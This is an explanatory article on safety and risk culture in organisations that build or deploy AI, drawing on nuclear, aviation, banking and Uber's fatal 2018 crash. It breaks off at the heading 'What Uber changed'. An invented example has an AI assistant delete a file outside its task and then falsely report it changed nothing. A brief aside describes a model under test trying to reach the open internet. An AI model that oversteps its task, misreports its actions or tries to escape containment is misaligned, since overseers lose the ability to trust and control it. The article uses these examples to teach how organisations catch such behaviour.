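# Immature safety and risk culture in AI organisations

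## What safety culture means and what makes it immature

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's everyday decisions. An international nuclear safety advisory group introduced the term after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and it has since spread to aviation, oil and gas, railways and medicine. An organisation's safety culture is immature when the way it handles danger depends on who is involved and what harm has already occurred, rather than on settled practice. Such an organisation may go years without an accident, but it cannot reliably tell whether the reason is skill or luck.

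Researchers and regulators now apply the idea to organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI), a field with its own terms. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the system, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic model. Frontier developers commonly publish a *safety framework*, a policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. With a major new model, they usually also publish a *system card*, the safety report on that model.

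These documents describe procedures and test results, but whether staff follow the procedures when a deadline is close is a matter of culture. Brundage and colleagues argue that good test results for a model do not establish that the company is safe, because risk also arises from the company's hardware and governance practices, and a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

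### Chernobyl and the first definition

The Chernobyl disaster happened during a test meant to make the plant safer. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need some minutes to start, and the engineers hoped the still-spinning turbine could drive the cooling pumps in the meantime. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) recounts that other power stations had declined the test because it meant bypassing the reactor's safety systems, but the Chernobyl management accepted it. In the half-hour before the explosions, the operators disabled one safety system after another to keep the test going. They had recently won an award for the amount of electricity they delivered, and one plant manager later told the chief investigator that a nuclear plant was only a big samovar (a Russian tea urn). The reactor's design made it unstable at low power, but that does not explain why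 nobody in charge was afraid of it.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 summary of the post-accident review meeting. INSAG used the term again in 1988, still without settling what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as a combination of traits and attitudes, in organisations and the people who work for them, which ensures that safety questions at a nuclear plant are "an overriding priority" and get "the attention warranted by their significance".

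"Overriding" means that safety outranks production and project schedules when they conflict, and INSAG expected an operator's written policy to say so. "Warranted by their significance" means that attention should be proportionate, so a culture that treats every minor defect as an emergency does not meet the definition either. INSAG also argued that attitudes are intangible but leave tangible traces, and that anyone who wants to judge a culture has to work from those traces. It added that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. INSAG expected every operator to reply that it already followed the listed good practices, so it included an appendix of questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

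The definition became well known, but the IAEA (1998) acknowledged that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it in practice. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records that by 2016 the agency had dropped the reference to nuclear plants, and the wording now covers "protection and safety" in general. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists definitions ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here", and concludes that there is no universal one. Definitions differ mainly on whether a negligent organisation has a bad safety culture or none. INSAG's wording implies that it has none. The broader usage, in which every organisation has a safety culture of some quality, is better for comparing companies.

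### Risk culture and where it differs

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors adopted a similar term, risk culture, for the norms by which an organisation notices, discusses, accepts and refuses risks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance on risk culture in late 2013 and a final version the following April. The draft, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), reported that failures of risk culture were often considered a root cause of the crisis, and cited the manipulation of the LIBOR interest rate and the "London whale" trading losses as further examples. A few months later, the Financial Stability Board (2014) stated as fact that weaknesses in risk culture had been a root cause, but its announcement offered no new evidence for this stronger claim.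 The announcement also quoted Julie Dickson, then Canada's chief bank supervisor, who said that risk culture had long been an informal part of a supervisor's work.

Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists areas for supervisors to examine, including the tone leaders set, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. A supervisor might ask whether a trader loses a bonus for taking too much risk, and whether a junior analyst can contradict a senior one.

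Safety culture and risk culture differ mainly in the priority they give to safety. INSAG's definition of safety culture ranks safety above output. No bank could adopt that rule, because banks make money by taking risks, so risk culture concerns whether the people who take a risk understand it, discuss it openly and answer for it. INSAG also wrote for a different audience, chiefly the senior managers of organisations whose work affects nuclear safety, while the Board wrote for outside supervisors who deal with a bank's directors.

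In practice the gap is narrower. Reason notes that no organisation exists only to be safe, and cites figures from the Dutch safety researcher Patrick Hudson for oil exploration, where very low-risk ventures return perhaps 8 per cent, moderate-risk ones 12 and high-risk ones 15. He also classes the collapse of Barings Bank and the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform as the same kind of accident. Barings managers in London had noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, but they put other matters first.

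A frontier developer needs the ideas of both safety culture and risk culture. Its tests may show a danger that should take priority over the launch date, and whether it does is a question of safety culture. When the developer releases a model with known weaknesses, it also accepts a risk on behalf of people who had no part in the decision. Risk culture concerns who accepted that risk, what they knew and what they stood to gain. The European Union has since applied the term "risk culture" to AI developers and given indicators of a healthy one.

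### Reason's components

The most widely used account of what makes up a good safety culture comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who set it out in a 1997 book and developed it in his 1998 article. He argues that safety is hard to see because when nothing goes wrong, people have nothing to notice and conclude that nothing will go wrong if they carry on as before. In industries with few accidents, the accident count stops being a guide, so people need other kinds of information to stay wary. Reason equates a safe culture with an informed one, in which those who run a system know its current weaknesses. He describes four other components that support it.

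A *reporting culture* is one in which people report errors and near misses, including their own. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if an AI model under test tries to reach the open internet and a misconfigured setting happens to stop it, the company can learn as much as it would from a real escape, without the harm. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes, however. Drawing on the work of two designers of aviation reporting schemes, Reason lists conditions that help: confidentiality, a short and simple form, quick feedback to the reporter, and a separation between the office that collects reports and the managers who can punish.

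A *just culture* draws a clear line between conduct that deserves discipline and conduct that does not. It is popularly called "no blame", but Reason thinks a blanket amnesty is neither feasible nor desirable, because colleagues know who is reckless and lose respect for managers who tolerate it. He shows where the line might fall using three aircraft technicians who each miss a crack in a fuselage at night. The first followed the rules and used a work stand and bright lights. The second walked under the aircraft with a torch to save effort. The third also used a torch, but the stand was broken, there were no lights and the aircraft was about to leave. All three made the same error with the same result, but only the second deserves blame. The airline is responsible in the third case because the equipment was missing. An evaluation engineer who runs half the planned tests on an AI model because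 the company has allotted no more computing time is in the same position as the third technician.

An organisation with a *flexible culture* can set aside its usual hierarchy when necessary and let whoever understands the problem decide. One with a *learning culture* can draw the right conclusions from its reports and is willing to make large changes when those conclusions require them. A company can lack this willingness even if it does well in every other respect. For example, an AI developer may collect excellent reports and treat the reporters fairly, but then make no change that would delay its work by a week.

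### Scales of maturity

Reason's components describe the goal, and researchers built scales to describe how far organisations are from it. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information. In *pathological* organisations, people hide it, and those who bring bad news suffer for it. In *bureaucratic* ones, people may ignore it, managers tolerate those who bring it, departments keep to their own responsibilities, and new ideas are treated as problems. In *generative* ones, people seek information, train colleagues to bring it, and investigate failures. Westrum (2004), in *A typology of organisational cultures*, chose information flow because it both affects and reveals the rest of a culture, although he considered the link between culture and safety not yet definitive.

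Three types proved too coarse for practical use. Hudson, at Leiden University, worked with the oil industry and colleagues including Dianne Parker and Matthew Lawrie on a scale with five levels. Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture* explains that they added a *reactive* level above the pathological one and a *proactive* level below the generative one. They renamed the middle, bureaucratic type *calculative* because companies at that level justify safety with risk calculations and cost-benefit analyses. The table below condenses the descriptions in Hudson's *Safety Culture*.

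| Level | Flow of safety information | What managers do about failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Hardly any; the company collects what the law requires | Deny that anything is wrong, and punish |
| Reactive | Managers demand figures, mostly after an accident | Blame individuals, then rewrite the procedures |
| Calculative | Many statistics go up, little comes back down | Keep to the targets and seldom question them |
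| Proactive | Managers go out and ask | Pay for repairs before an accident happens |
| Generative | Moves freely in both directions | Fix faults in the system that staff have identified |

Hudson also distinguishes caring about dangers from knowing about them. Managers at the pathological level do neither. Reactive managers know about the dangers but do not always care, while calculative managers care but do not always know what the dangers are.

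### One report at five companies

Suppose a company plans to launch an AI assistant on Thursday. On Tuesday, a tester reports that when she asked the model to tidy a folder, it deleted a file elsewhere and then said it had changed nothing outside the folder. This happened in three of two hundred runs, and she doesn't know why. The case is invented, but the conduct at each level follows Hudson's descriptions.

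At a **pathological** company, the tester's manager asks who else has seen her message and tells her not to put such things in writing. The launch team never hears about the message, and the company releases the assistant on Thursday. It files whatever test record the law requires. The next time the tester sees something odd, she will probably keep it to herself.

At a **reactive** company, the manager asks whether the fault has hurt any customer. No customer has the product yet, so the launch goes ahead. Three weeks later, the assistant deletes a client's accounts. Executives now want daily figures, somebody writes a strict new procedure for file deletion, and the engineer who approved the launch loses his job. The procedure is sensible, but it would not stop a model from sending emails nobody asked for.

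At the **calculative** company, the tester enters the fault in a form, and the software calculates a failure rate of 1.5 per cent, below the launch threshold of 2 per cent. The launch committee sees the number on a slide and never reads the three transcripts. Nobody asks whether a threshold that a team once chose for wrong answers makes sense for a model that misreports its own actions. The assistant launches on time with its paperwork complete, and the tester hears nothing more.

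At a **proactive** company, the head of testing reads the transcripts that afternoon and assigns two engineers to find the cause. The launch manager objects because customers are expecting the product. Hudson notes that managers at this level put safety before production and then find that their goals are incompatible. The two agree to launch on Thursday without file access, and somebody tells the tester what the engineers found.

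At a **generative** company, the tester can pause the launch herself, under a procedure that she and other testers wrote. The launch manager wants to know what else the model might be misreporting and why two hundred runs had seemed enough. If the engineers do not understand the fault by Thursday, the launch waits, and nobody blames the tester for the delay. The company tells teams working on other models what happened, even if their models have not shown the same behaviour.

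The launch date is a poor guide to a company's level of safety culture. A pathological company might postpone a launch because a journalist called, and a generative one might launch on time. Documents are not much better, since the calculative, proactive and generative companies would each have records of the three runs. An outsider who had only their system cards might not be able to tell these companies apart.

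Pathological and reactive companies are clearly immature by the definition given at the outset. Calculative companies are harder to classify. They have settled procedures, but when a finding fits none of them, the outcome depends on who happens to read it. INSAG's warning about mechanical practice applies here, and this weakness is serious for organisations that build AI, because new models behave in ways that nobody anticipated when writing the procedures.

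Hudson reports that his table distinguished reliably between companies in oil and gas, the industry his group wrote it for, but this does not establish that it would do so for AI developers. He also argues from logic that no company can jump from reactive to proactive, because proactive companies use systems that companies build at the calculative level. Moving down the scale is easier. Typically a company improves, its managers decide that they have solved the problem, and they cut the effort that produced the improvement. Teams within a company may also be at different levels, with a proactive security team working alongside a reactive product team.

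### What immaturity is not

A company can have an immature safety culture without bad intent, because only the pathological level involves indifference to harm. According to Hudson, companies above that level differ little in their values, and nearly all would sincerely call safety important. They differ in their beliefs about what causes accidents and in what they do day to day. A chief executive's sincere statements are therefore weak evidence that a company is mature, and its failures do little to show that its leaders are cynical.

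An old organisation can also have an immature safety culture. Reason describes the Royal Navy of the later nineteenth century, which had hundreds of years of experience of ships. It had no major war to fight, and officers won promotion by how shiny their ships were. Crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water. Young organisations have some advantages. Shell found it easier to build safety management into a new venture than to fit it to an existing business, and Hudson thinks that small organisations probably reach the higher levels of maturity more easily than large ones, which drift towards bureaucracy. A frontier developer that has grown from a small laboratory into a large company within a few years may lose the advantage of being small before it has built the procedures a large company needs.

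Missing paperwork is at most a symptom of an immature safety culture. After two chemical disasters in the 1970s, European plants had to produce safety cases, written arguments that a site is safe to operate, and many of these went straight onto a shelf. Auditors counted fire extinguishers to check that sites had the legally required number. Hudson still regards working procedures as necessary for an advanced culture, though not sufficient. Lacking a written safety framework is therefore a problem for an AI developer, but its safety culture may still be immature after it adopts one.

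Safety culture is closely related to safety climate and safety management systems. *Safety climate* is what staff say about safety at a given moment, which researchers usually measure with a survey. It can shift within weeks, for example after a popular safety chief resigns, while underlying habits stay the same. Hudson regrets the term and suggests that "weather" would have been a better word for the changeable part. A *safety management system* is the formal set of policies, responsibilities, hazard analyses, audits and corrective actions. It is documented and an auditor can check it, whereas culture governs what people do when the documents do not cover a case or nobody is checking.

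A management system can still change a culture. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) separates what an organisation *is*, the beliefs and attitudes of its members, from what it *has*, its practices and controls. He argues that persuasion rarely changes adults' beliefs, but new practices can, because people come to believe in what they regularly do. He therefore sides with the managers who think new practices can reshape a culture, against the academics who think it grows out of the whole membership. If he is right, an AI company could start changing its culture before its staff become more cautious, by giving testers the right to delay a launch and supporting the first one who uses it.

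## How a weak culture leads to accidents

Organisations that handle dangerous technology usually put several safeguards in a row, so that one can fail without anyone coming to harm. This works well against unrelated failures, such as a broken sensor and a typing error. It works much less well against a single event that disables several safeguards, such as a flood that reaches both a plant's main pump and its spare. Engineers call such an event a common cause. A weak safety culture can act as one, because the same deadlines, rewards and fears affect the people who run each safeguard.

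In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) describe how culture can lead to accidents. Employees learn from their organisation how much safety matters. This shapes their attitudes, what they think colleagues regard as normal, and how much control they think they have over working safely. These beliefs influence whether they follow procedures or take shortcuts, and each shortcut opens a gap in the organisation's defences. A review of the field from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggests that culture may matter most in complex, well-defended systems, where it can reduce latent errors, which are faults that go unnoticed until something else goes wrong.

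A weak culture can undermine several safeguards at once without anyone deciding to weaken them. At an AI developer, for example, a tester who is short of time might run only half the planned tests. Reviewers who know that executives want the launch might accept a summary without reading the transcripts. The monitoring team might set its alert threshold high because it has learned that alarms are unwelcome.

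### An illustration with three safeguards

Suppose a developer relies on tests before launch, a review of the results, and monitoring after launch, and that each safeguard fails in 14 per cent of launches on average. The public comes to harm only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the others more likely, this happens in 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14 of launches, or 0.27 per cent.

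Now suppose one launch in ten happens under a weak culture, perhaps because the team is racing a competitor. Each safeguard fails in 50 per cent of those launches and 10 per cent of the others. The average failure rate is still 14 per cent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50). Within each kind of launch, the safeguards still fail independently.

| Culture | Share of launches | Failure rate of each safeguard | All three fail | Contribution to the total |
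|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Weak | 10% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| Overall | 100% | 14% | 1.34% | 1.34% |

All three safeguards now fail together in 1.34 per cent of launches, about five times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Launches with a weak culture account for 93 per cent of these accidents.

An auditor who checked the safeguards one at a time could not tell whether their failures were independent, because each would fail 14 per cent of the time either way. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality would cut accidents to about a seventh if failures were independent, but only to about half if a weak culture linked them. Near misses are stronger evidence of a weak culture. If the tests and the review both fail and monitoring catches the problem, the chance that the launch took place under a weak culture rises from 10 per cent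 to about 61 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how much a weak culture raises the failure rates. If it raised them only from 10 to 20 per cent, all three safeguards would fail together about 1.3 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, a difference a company might reasonably ignore. The calculation does not show which case is closer to real life.

### Causes in past disasters

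Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other fields in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that somebody usually knew of the hazard and the organisation did not act, although people tend to regard such disasters as freak events.

Poor risk perception is one cause of accidents. Organisations often calculate the risk of disaster by multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate parts, and then disregard the result because it is tiny. The 0.27 per cent in the illustration is an estimate of this kind. Information also gets lost between departments, and confidence in a design can lead people to dismiss evidence against it. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, injured and killed patients while operators and regulators discounted the incidents.

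Distorted incentives are another cause. Kroll and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and, under business pressure, suppressed many of the safety activities that should have accompanied it. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. But it worked differently in the MAX in important ways, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

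The case fits the common-cause pattern because the same commercial pressure could weaken three separate safeguards: the company's own safety work, the regulator's review and the pilots' ability to respond. An AI developer would repeat the error over the tanker if it defended a new product with test results from another product that used the same model with different tools or users.

The pressure is worse in organisations that are always rushing. When a project runs late, managers often make up the time by cutting safety margins. Kroll and colleagues cite the USS *Scorpion*, a US Navy submarine lost after the navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. They also note that the Chernobyl plant delayed its safety test for many hours so that nearby factories would have enough electricity to meet their end-of-quarter quotas, which left the test to a late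 shift that did not recognise the danger.

Organisations that dislike bad news may also discard a correct warning. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing a core assumption in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors began the run that destroyed it.

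Symbolic compliance can hide all of these problems. This means carrying out the visible parts of risk management, such as audits and documentation, without reducing the risk. Kroll and colleagues note that having many irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than having none. People may produce such documents for innocent reasons, such as not wanting their team to look weak. In the illustration, the company would be complying symbolically if it counted three safeguards when one of them existed only on paper.

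### Circular explanations

These examples come from a work about disasters, so all of them ended badly. Official investigators often find a weak safety culture after an accident, as they did after the Texas City refinery explosion in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. If the accident is the main evidence that the culture was weak, using the culture to explain the accident is circular. Kroll and colleagues also believe that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in information technology. If they are right, many organisations must have these preconditions and still avoid disaster, so a collection of failures cannot show how much the preconditions add to the risk.

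With hindsight, writers can also blame culture for an accident even when they disagree about what happened. Reason describes operators at Chernobyl who disabled one safety system after another, whereas Kroll and colleagues write that the operators insisted they had followed procedure and that the investigation found no deviation from it. Both Reason and Kroll and colleagues conclude that the culture was to blame.

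To avoid this circularity, researchers can measure culture first and count accidents afterwards. Most of them survey staff to measure safety climate and compare the scores with injury records. They express the link as a correlation between −1 and 1, where a negative value means that better scores go with fewer injuries. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of −0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent.

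Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, appeared between 2006 and 2010. The psychologist Sharon Clarke published the earliest in 2006. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of workplace safety, most of which measured climate and outcomes at about the same time. Beus, Payne and colleagues separated studies by whether the climate survey or the injuries came first (*Safety Climate and Injuries*, 2010). The table gives correlations that the researchers corrected for imperfect measurement.

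| Meta-analysis | Number of results | Order of measurement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 6 | Climate, then accidents | −0.33 or −0.35 (later accounts differ) |
| Clarke | 25 | Accidents, then climate | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues | 6, all on groups | Not separated | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | 11, all on groups | Climate, then injuries | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | 10, all on groups | Injuries, then climate | −0.29 |

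Climate therefore predicts later injuries and is not merely a label people apply after an accident. But injuries predict later climate about as well. Staff who have seen colleagues get hurt appear to lower their opinion of the company's safety. A survey taken after an accident will record that change of opinion, so it is poor evidence of what the culture was like beforehand.

Beus and colleagues also found that the results varied widely between workplaces, and that climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods. The most dependable predictor was whether staff believed management was committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30. Their views of safety procedures and communication had no reliable link with later injuries, although only four results were available for each.

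Weak cultures may also distort injury records. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. If staff at companies with the weakest cultures are the most afraid to report, those companies will look safer than they are, and the true link between culture and harm will be stronger than the measured one.

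### Nuclear and chemical plants

Most injuries at work come from falls, cuts and strains, so studies of hazardous plants are more relevant to the accidents that worry AI researchers. Morrow and colleagues analysed a 2010 survey of 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating. Staff rated 60 statements on topics such as whether safety took priority over production. The researchers compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. Because the survey took place in 2010, only the 2011 figures clearly came after it.

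The overall score correlated statistically significantly with six measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, with correlations ranging from −0.26 to −0.45. Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in both years (−0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011). The ordinary industrial accident rate did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year, which suggests that a low injury count is weak evidence that the reactor is safe.

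Morrow and colleagues found that the relationships were generally stronger and more consistent within the same year than a year later, and they do not claim that culture caused the results. Some of their outcome measures are also partly judgements of culture, such as NRC inspectors' decisions about whether a fault reflects a wider problem in how people work. The shutdowns and the chemical impurities in plant systems are better evidence because they depend less on an inspector's opinion.

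Staff agreed most strongly with statements about their own responsibility for safety (an average of 6.54 out of 7), but this agreement predicted little. Whether colleagues had a questioning attitude was a better predictor, particularly of how many safety complaints people took to the regulator.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. It compared responses to twelve survey statements with incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. Sites where staff reported good routine housekeeping had fewer of the more serious environmental releases in the following year (correlation −0.42). Whether operators felt free to shut equipment down had almost no link with releases.

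The results of Payne and colleagues call for some caution. They calculated 96 correlations for environmental releases alone. Seven were statistically significant, when about five would be expected by chance. All seven were in the expected direction and four concerned housekeeping, so they are probably not just noise. Still, it would be unwise to conclude from this study that housekeeping matters and the authority to shut down does not.

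An important cause of rare events can produce a correlation of only about −0.3. In the illustration with three safeguards, a weak culture makes an accident 125 times as likely on any given launch, but the correlation between weak culture and accidents is only about 0.32 because most launches under a weak culture also end without an accident. The illustration does not show that culture has so large an effect in real plants, where something else could produce the correlation. For example, a site might have both unhappy staff and frequent breakdowns because its owner spends too little on it.

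Experiments that changed culture and then counted accidents would be stronger evidence. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* describes an earlier review of construction that found limited evidence that a broad safety campaign prevented injuries. The evidence that culture helps to predict harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that improving culture reduces it.

### Accidents that come from complexity

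The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a rival explanation in 1984. In a complex system, parts that all work as intended can interact in ways nobody foresaw, so accidents are normal even when people are careful. Extra safeguards may make things worse because they add complexity. Kroll and colleagues mention a case in which a faulty update to one safeguard, a widely used security tool, stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

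Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations*, which run hazardous systems with few accidents, are more hopeful than Perrow. They agree that complexity produces accidents, but they have found organisations that sustain good safety records with unreliable equipment. Staff in these organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, check one another's work and value maintenance. The engineer Nancy Leveson responds to Perrow that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model, and Kroll and colleagues agree. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

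Perrow's explanation also fits some disasters badly. Silicon Valley Bank's own risk department had found the weakness that brought the bank down, so the failure was not the result of an unforeseeable interaction. Engineers had likewise warned against launching the Challenger space shuttle in the cold. However, a company that stopped for every warning would never launch anything, and the correct warning is easy to pick out only after a disaster. Case histories seldom report how many other warnings were not followed by one.

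Complexity and culture are compatible explanations of accidents. A system's design determines which accidents are possible, while culture affects how early people notice one developing and whether they stop. Managers also choose how much complexity to accept when they decide to release a system that its engineers do not fully understand. Perrow's argument is strongest against the belief that a good culture can prevent every accident, which Kroll and colleagues do not hold, since they think organisations can reduce risk but never eliminate it.

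### Culture as something to install

Some critics accept that culture matters but doubt that managers can do much with the idea. The sociologist Susan Silbey objects that engineers treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system, to make an organisation safe. In her view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. A company that adopts a safety slogan but keeps the same leaders and incentives has changed very little.

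Kroll and colleagues apply this objection to their own recommendations. They favour appointing critics who look for ways a system could fail, but they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect because everyone knew the dissent was a formality. Likewise, they say that documentation and consulting outsiders can help if they have some influence over decisions, but can also become rituals. PNNL, a US national laboratory that reviewed the literature for the NRC, called for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen their safety cultures, which suggests that this process is still poorly understood.

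The objection applies more to quick fixes than to culture change in general. Reason argued that new practices can change beliefs over time, and Kroll and colleagues give an example from software. At many large technology companies, the *site reliability engineers* who keep online services running work with an "error budget", an agreed limit on how much a service may fail. If a service exceeds it, the company can delay new features until the service is stable. Senior managers can usually override the delay, but the companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review afterwards.

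The budget works because managers commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. It also serves their interests, because the company loses money when its service goes down. A company may not lose money when its AI model harms strangers. In such cases, Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure will have to come from outside the company, for example from regulators.

### Evidence from AI organisations

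The case for applying this to AI developers rests partly on analogy. AI Safety Book's *Organizational Risks*, a section of an online textbook, says accidents in AI development are likely without a culture of safety, and gives Challenger and Chernobyl as examples of catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues also argue from older disasters, although they are mainly concerned with AI systems already in use and reject the focus on hypothetical future ones. They say AI companies reward releases and growth, give safety reviewers no veto, and pass unwelcome research findings to lawyers and publicists. They present these practices as signs of the same hazards but do not measure how common the practices are.

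More direct evidence comes from studies of people who work on AI. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which practitioners struggled to connect checks on a model with the dangers of the wider system, found it hard to use internal tools meant to put ethical principles into practice, and reported that their organisation's structure and incentives hindered their work. Kroll and colleagues think these studies broadly validate their lessons. The studies support the claim that these obstacles exist, but they rely on practitioners' accounts, whereas the nuclear survey compared scores at 63 sites with what later happened there.

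Another cited example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company systematically ignored internal research on how Instagram's engagement algorithms affected the mental health of teenage girls. If her account is right, Meta had the information it needed, but its managers failed to act on it. Her testimony concerns one company and a system that ranks posts, so it is weak evidence of how often frontier developers ignore their own findings.

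## Failures at organisations that deploy AI

After serious accidents, outside investigators have examined the records and interviewed the staff of some organisations that deploy AI. The most detailed account concerns the ride-hailing company Uber. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the unit running the tests, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, had an inadequate safety culture.

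### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. The operator, an employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The table shows the last six seconds before the collision, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

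| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", then settles on "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane | Still looking down |
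| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not predict Herzberg's path across the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian. Yet the people who trained Uber's operators had prepared them for jaywalkers, a hazard that the software's designers had not adequately covered. The training used motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators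 that they met jaywalkers on the road. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

### The decisions behind the crash

Uber chose the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than a set limit (about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity), the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If, after the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The NTSB accepted that a delay might be reasonable in a system still under development, but thought it made other safeguards more important.

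Uber had disabled one of those safeguards, the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. It turned the system off during self-driving because Uber's radars and Volvo's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that the factory system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, recreated the crash with a dummy, and its standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably. After Herzberg's death, Uber resolved the radar conflict by changing the frequency of its own radars, and kept both systems running.

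Another safeguard had been a second employee in the passenger seat, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed the company to run more cars. The tablet made recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it, and she had no colleague to spot a hazard or object to her using her phone. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

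Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding so many cases through occasional checks should have suggested a wider problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

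The operator's inattention was also a predictable risk. People tend to stop paying close attention to a machine that seldom fails, and the more reliable it is, the worse they become at noticing when it goes wrong. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber was relying on her to stay alert alone at night.

The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Nobody had the sole job of working out how the separate decisions affected the total risk. Suppressing the brakes, disabling Volvo's system and removing the second employee all made the car more dependent on the operator, while weak supervision made it less likely that she would be watching.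 Weak safety management of this kind is a common cause that can defeat several safeguards at once.

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

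The investigators judged Uber's culture after a death, so hindsight may have influenced them, but some of their evidence does not depend on the crash. For example, Uber applied its drug-testing policy for operators only sporadically. The operator's supervisor came to the scene but did not ask her to take a test. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had affected her driving, but the lapse shows how casually the company treated its own rules.

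Prosecutors found no basis for criminally charging Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Under Reason's account of a just culture, she would deserve some blame because she broke a rule she knew. But Uber had designed its tests so that one person's lapse could kill someone, and punishing her did not fix that design.

### What Uber changed

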